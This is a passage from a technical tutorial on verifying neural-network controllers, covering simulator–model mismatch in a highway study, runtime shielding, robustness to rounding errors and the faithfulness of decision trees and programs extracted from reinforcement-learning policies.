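| Motion | continuous | a sequence of short steps |

The simulator's original "brake" action can make a car speed up. If a car is driving at 10 with a target speed of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car accelerates to reach it. A proof about the specified actions doesn't apply to a network trained with the simulator's original ones, so Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration before training their networks.

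The simulator moves the other cars according to the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to explain traffic jams. It suits that purpose, but its drivers almost never make an emergency stop, so training among them gives a network little incentive to keep enough distance for one.

In 181 of the crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car, the smaller network's car would have crashed even if it had braked fully, although the dL proof implies that full braking is safe. This happened because the simulator, like most, calculates motion in small time steps, and the steps were too coarse. For example, a car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a simulator keeps the speed constant during each tenth of a second and lowers it only afterwards, the car needs 41 metres and would hit an obstacle 40.5 metres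 away. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it stops after 40.1 metres. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but the car still crashed under the network's control in almost all cases.

They conclude that the current highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They took the specification as correct, but concede that the simulator may sometimes be more accurate. A proof can't settle which is more accurate, because it takes the model as given. But simulations started from the verifier's counterexamples did reveal the disagreement between the specification and the simulator, which 1,000 ordinary drives had not.

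### Shielding instead of proving

An engineer can also keep the unsafe network and check each of its actions at runtime. VeriPhy, a system by Bohrer and colleagues, checks them with the ModelPlex monitor and switches to a fallback controller whenever an action fails the check. In the highway study, the fallback is braking.

In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer proposed a more flexible shield called justified speculative control. It uses the same monitor but also uses the probability that many networks give each action. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.6 to accelerating, 0.3 to keeping the current speed and 0.1 to braking, and only accelerating is unsafe. VeriPhy would brake, while justified speculative control would keep the current speed, the more probable of the two safe actions. Engineers can also use the shield during training, so the agent can explore without taking actions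 that the monitor rejects.

Prebet and colleagues tested both methods on the larger network, with 1,000 drives for each entry:

| | Network alone | VeriPhy | Justified speculative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Ordinary traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking car ahead: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Braking car ahead: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

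A network that almost always crashed behind a braking car became safe in this test without retraining. In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy lowered the reward because it also replaced actions that would not have led to a crash in the simulator. Justified speculative control did not lower the reward.

The "speculative" part of the method concerns situations that the model doesn't cover. A second monitor compares the environment's behavior with the dL model, and if they differ, the shield lets the agent act freely. Fulton and Platzer reason that a proof based on a false model no longer justifies any restriction. This is defensible during training, where an agent may learn to handle the unexpected situation. On a road, the shield switches off when something unexpected happens, which is when many engineers would want it most.

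In the highway study, the simulator differed from the model so often that this second monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced it with a simpler check that the state was still inside the invariant. They had to relax that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. They write that shielding provably avoids the crashes, but the proof is about the dL model. The zeros in the table come from the simulator, so they are partly an experimental result.

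A large practical advantage of shielding is that the size of the network hardly matters, because the shield evaluates one formula for the current state and doesn't use the weights. Shielding also tolerates a bad network, whereas a proof done in advance fails if a single reachable input leads to a forbidden action.

An advance proof has other advantages. Prebet and colleagues point out that the network can run without a monitor, which matters when there is no obvious fallback, or when the action is a real number and the shield can't go through a list of alternatives. Engineers can also use the verifier's counterexamples to find faults in the network that a shield may hide. An agent trained behind a shield never needs to learn which actions are unsafe, and may be dangerous without the shield.

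The shield is also software and may contain errors. VeriPhy includes a verified route from the model to machine code, but the highway experiments used a Python version without this guarantee. Shielding and proof both need a correct envelope and environment model. For a large network, only shielding currently works. For a small one, it makes sense to attempt the proof first and to use the counterexamples if it fails.

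### Rounding errors as an opponent

The proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but a chip stores each value to a limited number of digits. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that even a tiny rounding error can invalidate an envelope.

Their example is a robot at distance p from an obstacle. It chooses a speed v towards the obstacle at least every T seconds, and the envelope allows any v ≥ 0 with p − T·v ≥ 0. This is safe with exact numbers. But if the robot tries to stop and a small error leaves it moving at 0.01 metres per second, it moves a metre every 100 seconds and eventually hits the obstacle. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the envelope doesn't allow the robot to reverse. If the robot may also move backwards, it can correct the error by choosing a v with p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

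Such an envelope is called robust. To define the term precisely, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert use differential game logic, whose two players have the names Angel and Demon. The formula is

start → [(sensor error ; chooseᵈ ; action error ; environment)∗] safe

The small d means that Demon chooses an action from the envelope. Angel chooses the errors, within fixed bounds, and everything the environment does. The box is true if Demon has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever Angel does.

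No algorithm can decide every formula of this logic, so they give a stronger condition in real arithmetic, which is decidable. In every state of the invariant and for every sensor error, the envelope must contain an action that it would still allow after the worst action error. An envelope that fails this condition may still be robust, because the failure may occur in a state that the system never reaches.

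A robust envelope contains a suitable action in every state, but the network still has to choose one. For the robot that can reverse, the query is

p ≥ 0 ∧ −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ → p − T·(g(p) + ε) ≥ 0

This is the usual VerSAILLE query with one more variable, the error ε, so existing verifiers can handle it.

The published cruise-control envelope is not robust, because its invariant relies on braking at exactly the maximum B. In the earlier example, with B = 100 and a gap closing at a speed of 20, the car needs a distance of 2 to stop. If the gap is 2.01 and an error reduces the braking to 99, the car needs 2.02 and crashes. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert changed the envelope to leave a margin for this error and proved the new version safe and robust. The network from the earlier study passed the new check, even with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration.

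They repeated the verification for three other networks:

| Network | Time with exact numbers | Time with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.02 min | 9.3 min |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.92 min | 27.45 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.75 min | 19.1 min |

When a network chooses among a few fixed actions by scoring them, the proof has to show that two actions are both safe wherever their scores are so close that an error could change the choice between them.

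Once a network is safe with errors up to δ, a tool called Daisy can generate code whose rounding error provably stays below δ. The code uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. The cruise-control networks needed at most 32 bits per number and the aircraft networks 42, and Daisy took between 1.5 and 2 hours for each. Allowing a larger error can also make the code faster, though the networks gained almost no speed. For the robot, whose controller is a short formula rather than a network, a generous error bound cut the bits per number from 32 to at most 17 and the running time from 68 machine cycles to 30.

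### How far the method reaches

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLU units. This is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but earlier proofs for unlimited time in similar settings had not gone beyond 30 units. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of units, but on an easier problem. They check whether the output stays the same for small changes around one given input, whereas a safety proof has to cover the whole invariant.

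The figure of 270 is not a sharp limit. The larger highway network had 512 units, and the same tool listed all its counterexample regions, a task that often takes longer than verifying a safe network. Training also affects verification time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compare two networks of the same size in a navigation benchmark from the 2025 competition. CORA needed 423 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2 seconds to verify the one trained to withstand small changes in its inputs. Teuber and colleagues describe a shortage of safe networks as the current bottleneck for further case studies, since a verifier can't prove an unsafe network safe.

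Another requirement is a safe envelope, and *CESAR* (2023) describes a way to generate one. The engineer writes a model with blanks for the invariant and for the condition under which each action is allowed, and CESAR fills them in. For a train that can accelerate or brake and must stop before the end of the track, braking is always allowed, and accelerating is allowed only if the remaining distance is large enough. The invariant should contain the states from which some sequence of choices keeps the train safe forever, so finding it again means finding the states from which a game can be won.

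*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to suggest control strategies, which are later translated into formal constraints. The model is prompted for a simple strategy and is allowed to make special assumptions, such as starting at a particular equilibrium point. Such a strategy may be enough to show that a system can be kept safe, but it's less suitable for checking a network, because that check needs a wide envelope.

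The environment model is harder to replace with computation. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested the gap between model and reality with a small racing car. They didn't use dL, but their results bear on any proof that depends on a model. A neural network steered the car through hallways using only a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the walls in many directions. The closed-loop tool Verisig verified several networks for 7 seconds of driving, but it could handle only about 40 laser rays, while a full scan has 1,081.

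Ivanov and colleagues then ran the verified controllers on the real car. With all reflective surfaces in the hallway covered, the car drove safely in roughly 90% of the runs. The crashes happened because some laser rays still returned wrong distances, a fault the model did not include. The car crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered. Adding similar faults to the simulation reproduced the unsafe behaviour, but the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time could not easily train a network to handle them.

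## What makes an extracted program faithful

Verifiers can handle networks with a few hundred units, but many policies are far larger. Extraction is a possible way around this limit. An engineer fits a short program P to the network N, proves a property φ of P, and concludes that N has the property too:

1. P is faithful to N.
2. P satisfies φ.
3. Therefore, N satisfies φ.

Papers about extraction invite this argument, but whether it is valid depends on what "faithful" means.

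In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study five drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange short messages, and have 200 steps to capture three targets. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's neural policy, and the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of sampled states. They then built a probabilistic model from the trees and used the model checker PRISM to compute a 0.3% chance of a collision per episode, below their limit of 1%. This result applies to the trees, though, and may not hold for the networks that fly the drones.

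To compare the possible meanings of "faithful", let φ be the usual safety claim, start → [(a := P(x) ; environment)∗] safe. The environment model stays the same when N replaces P.

| Sense of "faithful" | Definition | Does the box formula carry over from P to N? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reward | P and N earn the same reward on average | no |
| Fidelity | P and N choose the same action in a certain share of sampled states | no |
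| Uniform action bound | the actions of P and N differ by at most ε in every state | only if P is safe with enough margin |
| Approximate bisimulation | each system can copy every step of the other and stay within ε of it | only if P is safe with enough margin |
| Refinement | P can do everything that N can do | yes |
| Exact equivalence | P and N choose the same action in every state | yes, and so do diamond formulas |
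| Agreement under internal interventions | changing a value inside N has the effect that P predicts | yes if this is true for every input, no if it is true only for a sample |

### Equal reward and fidelity

Suppose P completes every trip and earns 10 each time. N drives faster and earns 11 on 999 trips out of 1,000, but on the remaining trip it crashes and earns −989. Both average 10 per trip, but only N ever crashes. Equal average reward does guarantee equal crash rates in the special case where a trip earns −1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, because the average reward is then the negative of the crash rate.

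Suppose the network in the thermostat example from the first section behaves like the eager controller, and the extracted program is the safe controller. They differ only in mild rooms, where the network heats and the program waits, so a sample of 99 cold rooms and one mild room gives a fidelity of 99%. The network can still overheat the room, although the program never does. A sample of 100 cold rooms would give a fidelity of 100%, and the network would be just as unsafe.

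### From one step to a whole run

Fidelity concerns single steps, while a box formula about a loop covers whole runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses this distinction between stepwise and multi-step guarantees as one of three ways to classify verification methods.

If the program P and the neural policy N agree with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that they agree for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, disagreements are rarely independent. The same 99% fidelity over 100-step runs could mean that P and N disagree at every step in 1% of runs and never in the rest, or that they disagree exactly once in every run.

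Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that doesn't assume independence. Let ε be the chance of a disagreement per step, H the number of steps, and p̂ the chance that P has a collision. Then the chance that N has a collision is at most

p̂ + H·ε

If P and N run from the same start with the same random events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. They must therefore disagree at some point for N to collide in a run where P doesn't, and the chance that they disagree is at most H·ε.

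For the drones, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and Farooq and Iqbal themselves call it vacuous. Lowering it to 1% would require a tree with 99.9965% fidelity, and even that would be too low if five drones can each disagree with their trees.

They therefore also simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six properties compared. The differences were at most 0.6 percentage points for safety, but 4.4 points for capturing all three targets. Most disagreements between the trees and the networks were probably harmless, since only 7% happened when another drone was within a distance of 2.

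This simulation is good evidence about the networks, but neither the trees nor PRISM's result about them makes it any stronger. The trees would be more useful if they allowed conclusions about situations that nobody had simulated. Farooq and Iqbal suggest using them this way, by running PRISM again with different starting positions and without fitting new trees. But they measured the fidelity with starting positions spread evenly over the grid. Of the disagreements they found, 68% happened when a drone had at least three others within communication range, as drones that start in a cluster would.

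### A bound on every action

A uniform bound limits the network's error in every state, but an error within the bound can still cause a crash. In the car example from the earlier sections, the car is at position p > 0, the wall is at 0 and T = 1. The extracted program sets v = −p/2, which halves the distance to the wall in each pass, so the car never reaches it. If the network's velocity differs from the program's by at most 0.1 in every state, it can be −p/2 − 0.1. The car then moves to p/2 − 0.1, and it crashes if p ≤ 0.2.

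The car also gets there from far away. Starting at 10, it moves to 4.9, 2.35, 1.075, 0.4375 and 0.11875, then reaches about −0.04 on the sixth pass.

An error that is always below p/2 never causes a crash, because the network's velocity is then greater than −p/2 − p/2 = −p and the next position is greater than zero. This bound shrinks as the car approaches the wall, so no fixed bound works for every position.

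A fixed bound is enough if the program's car stays far enough from the wall. Each pass halves any existing gap between the network's car and the program's car, and adds at most 0.1. The gap therefore never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which is 0.2. If the program's car always stays more than 0.2 from the wall, the network's car can't hit it. The program v = −p/2 fails this stricter test because its car gets arbitrarily close to the wall. The program v = −(p − 1)/2 moves its car toward a point 1 unit before the wall, so it meets the test from any start more than 0.2 from the wall.

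*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a general method for verifying a complicated system by checking a simpler model against a property adjusted for the distance between the system and the model. If the check fails, one can look for a closer model and try again.

The method depends on whether the system shrinks or amplifies deviations. If each step doubled the gap instead of halving it, an error of 0.1 per step could add up to more than 100 after ten steps. A uniform bound is also of little use for a policy with a few fixed actions, such as braking or accelerating. A bound smaller than the difference between any two actions requires P and N to agree exactly, while a larger one allows N to accelerate where P brakes.

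### Bisimulation, refinement and equivalence

A bisimulation matches the states of two systems, here P with its environment and N with the same environment. Matched states must satisfy the same basic conditions, and each system must be able to copy every step of the other and end in a matched state. A box formula that is true in a state of P's system is then also true in any matched state of N's system. Suppose [α]φ is true in a state of P's system, and N's system takes an α-step from a matched state. P's system can copy the step, and φ is true where it ends. The two end states match, so by induction on the length of the formula, φ is also true after N's step.

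In an approximate bisimulation, matched states may be up to ε apart. The two cars above are an example with ε = 0.2. Every run of N then has a run of P close to it, but a state close to a safe one can still be unsafe, so P needs a margin.

Refinement needs no margin. It is the relation that Teuber and colleagues use to transfer box formulas from a control envelope to a network.

Extracted programs usually give exactly one action for each state. This limits the usefulness of refinement, because a network always outputs an action and so can refine such a program only by choosing the same action in every state that matters. It would be better to extract a program that allows a range of actions. For the car, this could be "choose any velocity between −0.6p and −0.4p". Every pass then leaves at least 40% of the distance, so the program is safe, and a verifier can check whether the network stays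 within the range. A narrower range describes the network more precisely, but the network is more likely to leave it. Every network refines the program "do anything", so refining that program guarantees nothing useful.

Similarly, Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing each estimated probability in their model with a range and having PRISM use the worst value in it. They expect this to raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, which is still below the limit. However, each range would be a statistical estimate with 99% confidence, so a small chance of error would remain.

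If P and N are exactly equivalent, they define the same set of runs, so every formula about the system's behaviour, including diamond formulas, that holds for one also holds for the other. Exact equivalence is sometimes easy to establish. For example, one of the car networks from the earlier section, g(p) = −0.5·ReLU(p), equals −p/2 for every positive p. In a finite environment, a tool can also query the network for its action in every reachable state. Farooq and Iqbal mention a tool called COOL-MC that builds its model this way and so avoids the approximation, although it handles only one agent. The result is a lookup table, with all the drawbacks of lookup tables as explanations.

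Agreement under internal interventions requires more than matching outputs. Researchers change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as P predicts. If P's predictions are correct for every input, including when researchers change nothing, P and N are exactly equivalent and the box formula carries over. If researchers have tested only a sample of inputs, an untested input may still lead to a crash.

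### Finite models with bisimulation bounds

For a probabilistic system, one can also try to measure how far it is from a bisimulation. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, developed a method for environments that are continuous and unknown. They run a trained policy, record what happens, and train three things from the recordings:

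- An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each state into a short string of bits. For CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, nine bits are enough.
- A distilled policy chooses an action for each string.
- A finite model gives the probability that each action leads from one string to another.

The encoder and the distilled policy together can control the real system, while a model checker analyses the distilled policy in the finite model.

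Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "unsafe", and each action is equally likely to lead from either state into any given group of bisimilar states. This condition is so strict that a state that leads to failure with probability 0.1 is not bisimilar to one that does so with probability 0.1001. Delgrange and colleagues therefore use a distance between states, which is zero for bisimilar states and at most 1 when only labels count. This distance limits how much two states can differ in the probability of events such as reaching a failure. A discount factor γ below 1 gives an event after t steps the weight γᵗ, so later events count less.

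Let D be the average distance between a real state and its bit string, and let L be the average error in the finite model's probabilities for the next string. Both averages are over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run, in proportion to how often it visits them. The encoder copies the labels into the string, so any distance must come from later steps. After one step, the average distance is again D, because one more step doesn't change the long-run proportions. The model's error adds at most L. Therefore

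D ≤ γ(D + L), and so D ≤ γL/(1 − γ)

The environment is unknown, so nobody can calculate L exactly. Delgrange and colleagues ran the distilled policy and estimated an upper bound on L. They used a precision of 0.01 and a confidence of 99.5%, for which their formula requires about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent samples, but consecutive states in a run depend on each other.

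Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training so that it reduces the error L directly, and distilled policies up to ten times faster. They report the following results for γ = 0.99. At this value γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the bound on D is 99 times the loss:

| Task | Number of bit strings | Estimated bound on L | Resulting bound on D | Discounted failure probability in the finite model |
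|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Since D can't exceed 1, none of these bounds limits the real failure probability. For a bound of 0.05, L would have to be about 0.0005. The estimate of L would also have to be much more precise, because the factor of 99 also multiplies any error in it. Reducing the uncertainty in the final bound to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

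The estimate is part of the problem because it can be large even for a perfect model. Suppose an action leads to one of two strings with equal probability, and the finite model has the same probabilities. Then L is 0, but the estimate is 0.5, because it measures the probability the model gave to strings that did not occur. The models may therefore be much better than they appear in the table, but we can't establish this from the bounds.

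The last column uses γ = 0.99, so a failure after 200 steps counts only 0.13 as much as an immediate one. The CartPole value could therefore mean that about 3% of runs fail almost immediately, or that about 24% fail at step 200.

The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, as Delgrange and colleagues state. They compare the distilled policy with the original by reward, but equal reward between P and N doesn't carry box formulas over. The natural use of their method is to deploy the distilled policy and discard the original. Other researchers avoid the transfer argument by training a readable policy from the start. Saulières lists 54 works that do this, more than the number that fit a substitute to an existing policy.

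Even for the distilled policy, an average can't establish a box formula, because one rare state may be enough to cause a crash. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of an average hiding an error. The policy that collects the data almost never enters a certain region, where every reward is negative. The learned model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state there, but this barely affects its average error. The best policy according to the model then goes straight to that region.

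Their solution is to limit how much a policy may change. They prove a bound on the model's error for a new policy using only data from the old one, provided that each action's probability grows by a factor of less than 1/γ. For γ = 0.99, an action with probability 0.5 must stay below about 0.505. The new policy must also keep the same set of possible actions in each state, so a deterministic policy can't change at all. They use the result to train agents for Atari games, where many small changes are acceptable. The bound is less helpful for comparing a finished network with a program extracted from it.

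*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully. Delgrange and colleagues measure the model's error instead of assuming it is faithful, but the errors they measured are large.

### Several programs for the same behaviour

More than one program can fit a policy well. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 decision nodes when depth is limited to 15 and about 4,200 when it is limited to 20. Fidelity is 97.9% for the smaller trees and 98.3% for the larger ones, and both satisfy 16 of the 18 properties that Farooq and Iqbal checked.

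A safety proof applies to the network as long as the network refines the program in the proof, even if other programs also fit. If the network refines several programs, the box formulas proved for any of them are true of the network, so an engineer can choose whichever is easiest to reason about.

Programs that fit the same data equally well can differ in what they predict a network will do in new situations. Suppose a network brakes behind other cars, and two programs fit the data perfectly. One brakes when the gap is under 20 metres, and the other brakes when the vehicle ahead fills more than a certain fraction of the camera image. If all the cars in the data have the same width, the programs agree on every example. Behind a lorry, which looks larger at the same distance, the second program brakes earlier than the first. Testing the network behind lorries can therefore show which program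 describes it better, while collecting more data with cars of the same width can't.

Farooq and Iqbal report that distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the decisions in their trees, and they present such figures as an aid for auditing the controller. But these figures describe particular trees, and other trees with the same fidelity may rely on different features. Before using such a figure to explain what the network responds to, one should at least check that it stays similar across several equally faithful trees.

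### The right behaviour from a different computation

A program can also match the network on every input but describe its computation incorrectly. Consider a robot with a left and a right bumper, each of which is 1 when pressed and 0 otherwise. The robot should turn if exactly one is pressed. The extracted program is

    count := left + right
    if count = 1 then turn
    else drive on

The network has two hidden units, ReLU(left − right) and ReLU(right − left), and turns if their sum is positive. The program and the network choose the same action in all four cases, so a box formula about the robot's movements holds for the program exactly when it holds for the network. But the network doesn't compute the program's count of pressed bumpers. That count is 0 when neither bumper is pressed and 2 when both are, while both hidden units are 0 in both cases.

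This doesn't affect a safety proof for the network as it is, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change the network. Suppose the robot should now reverse when both bumpers are pressed. The program needs one more rule, for count = 2. An engineer who believed that the network also counted might try to retrain only its last layer. This can't work, because the last layer receives the same values whether both bumpers are pressed or neither is. The same mistake could mislead someone who wants to monitor the count inside the network, or lead someone to claim that the network has learned to count.

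Knowing how the network computes its action can also help when the behavioural evidence is incomplete. In the braking example, both programs fit the available data but describe different computations inside the network. If researchers found that the network estimates the distance and uses this estimate to decide whether to brake, they would have a reason to expect the first program to predict correctly how the network responds to lorries, even before testing it on one.

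## Copying a policy into a decision tree or program

Most extraction methods run the network, record the action it outputs in each state, and fit a decision tree or program to the record. The simplest version of this often produces a copy that fails when it runs by itself, even if it closely matches the network on the recorded states.

### Why copies drift

Suppose a network keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A recording of its driving then contains almost no states near the edge. A tree fitted to the recording may choose the right action in 99.9% of the recorded states, but one wrong action puts the car slightly off course. The tree has no examples of how to steer back from there, so it may drive straight on.

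If the tree makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step and never returns to the middle, it is off course for an average of about 5 of its first 100 steps and about 368 of its first 1,000.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. If the copy P disagrees with the network N in a share ε of the states that N visits, then

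J(P) ≤ J(N) + T²ε

As in Farooq and Iqbal's bound for the drones, the chance that P ever disagrees with N is at most Tε, and from then on P can lose at most 1 per step, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. In some tasks the extra loss does grow with T², so no better general bound exists for plain imitation.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects examples in the states that the copy itself reaches:

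1. Run the network, record its actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy, and record which action the network would have chosen in each state along the way.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and fit a new copy to the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the copy that does best on separate test runs.

In the lane example, the second round adds states near the edge, together with the network's steering back to the middle. The bound becomes

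J(P) ≤ J(N) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the smallest average error that any single copy of the chosen kind can achieve on the states from all rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over afterwards. If the network needs two steps to bring the car back, u is 2. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is then about 2 plus the constant. But if a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

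The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also assumes a learning method with properties that decision trees lack, so DAgger with trees is a heuristic. A neural network is a convenient teacher for DAgger because it can label as many states as the algorithm needs, unlike a human teacher such as the person who steered a car in the game Super Tux Kart in one of Ross and colleagues' experiments.

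Both bounds limit only the expected cost, so a safety proof about the copy would not carry over to the network. The same was true of equal reward in the previous section.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, so much of a tree's size can go to decisions that hardly matter. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an extension of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward.

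It uses the network's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. The weight of a state is the difference between the value of the network's own action and that of the worst action:

w(s) = Q(s, N(s)) − min Q(s, a)

For example, suppose that on an empty road, keeping speed has a Q-value of 96 and braking has 95, while in front of an obstacle, braking has 90 and keeping speed has 0. The weights are the differences, 1 and 90. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the obstacle state appears 90 times as often, and a standard tree-fitting algorithm will get it right first. If a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

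Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the policy with higher fidelity performs worse. It disagrees with the network in a share of states that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet it earns no reward. A second policy disagrees in a fixed share of states but earns all but a small constant of the reward. Using the costs as weights correctly ranks the second policy higher. The factor u also no longer appears separately in the error bound, since the costs are now part of ε, and the bound grows only linearly with T as long as the tree is accurate in the critical states.

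VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned a perfect reward on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and the cart-pole task. For Pong, the trees received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the image.

Bastani and colleagues then proved several properties of the trees. In simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. They tried to prove the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

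The ball moves in straight lines and the tree divides the state space into regions with flat sides, so forty steps of play can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which a standard solver can handle. The solver found a starting state from which the tree loses. The tree no longer lost after Bastani and colleagues made the paddle slightly longer, so their theorem applies to the same tree in a slightly easier game.

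They checked two properties for cart-pole. The first is that the pole stays nearly upright for ten time steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. The second, which covers unlimited time, is that the cart and pole return to balance from any state in a certain region. They proved this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. The proof assumes that the physics follows a polynomial approximation of degree 5. For the original Pong, they had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could verify only robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not change the tree's action.

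All these proofs are about the trees. The networks also played perfectly in tests, but nobody has proved that the simplified-Pong network never loses. VIPER was meant to replace the network with a verified tree.

### Searching for a program

A program can contain formulas and running totals that would take a tree many branches to imitate, but it is harder to find. Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced a search method called NDPS ("neurally directed program search") in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator.

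Their programs switch between PID controllers, which engineers have long used to keep a quantity at a target value. A PID controller adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the latest change, each multiplied by a constant. One of the programs, in plain words, is:

    if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line
    then steer the engine speed towards 0.44
    else steer the engine speed towards 0.40

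Both branches use the constants 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 for the three terms.

The search starts from a sketch, which is a partial program that fixes the general form. It then works as follows, according to Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*:

1. Record the network's actions in a set of states, using DAgger to add states that the program reaches.
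2. Generate many candidate programs with blanks for the constants.
3. Choose the constants so that each candidate imitates the network as well as possible.
4. Keep the candidate that earns the most reward, and improve it through small changes, scoring each version on a mixture of reward and agreement with the network.

Most programs never finish a lap, and a program that crashes at the first bend gives the search little information about what to change. Comparing a program's actions with the network's gives even bad programs a score. When Verma and colleagues removed the network, the sketch or some of the recorded inputs, twelve hours of searching often produced no program that could complete a race.

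NDPS can only imitate the network it receives, which may behave in a way that no short program can. Suppose the ideal braking force is 5 on dry roads and 1 on wet ones, but the program has no input for wetness. The penalty is the squared error, multiplied by nine on wet roads. A program that imitates the best network, weighting both kinds of road equally, brakes with force 3, for a total penalty of 2² + 9·2² = 40. The best program without that input brakes with force 1.4, for a total penalty of 14.4.

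PROPEL, a method from *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), avoids this by alternating two steps. It improves a neural policy slightly by gradient training, then projects the result back onto the programs by imitation, and starts the next round from the new program. In the braking example, let each training step move the dry force 10% of the way to 5 and the wet force 90% of the way to 1. Projection replaces the two forces with their average:

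| Round | Program before | Dry and wet force after training | Program after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 and 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.58 and 1.02 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.67 and 1.03 | 1.35 |

The program approaches 1.4 because the network never moves far from what a program can express. The real method has no such guarantee, since searching all programs for the best imitation is hard. Its evaluation on TORCS used 25 random seeds, which was sensible because the simulator can give different results even with the same seed.

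NDPS and PROPEL both produce a program that an engineer could analyse, but the analysis would apply only to the program, because neither method guarantees that the program agrees with the network outside the sampled states.

### A program that comes with an invariant

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by He Zhu and colleagues, makes the proof part of the search for a program, rather than attempting it after the program has been fitted. The user supplies a sketch and a safety requirement. The method searches for a program that resembles the network and has an inductive invariant, which is the loop invariant of the earlier sections. When the proof fails, the counterexample guides the next attempt.

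In the example of the car in front of the wall, let T = 1 and let the sketch be v := −c·p, with the constant c left blank. Suppose c = 1.2 best imitates some network. The verifier rejects this because a car at position 1 would move to −0.2. The next attempt is c = 0.5, which gives the safe controller from the earlier sections, with invariant p > 0.

Zhu and colleagues then keep the network and add a shield that switches to the program when the network's action would lead out of the invariant. The two-unit network from the earlier section drove a car from 10 to 0.2375 in five passes and hit the wall on the sixth. With the shield, the sixth pass uses the program's velocity and takes the car to about 0.119. All the network's later actions would also cause a crash, so the program controls the car from then on.

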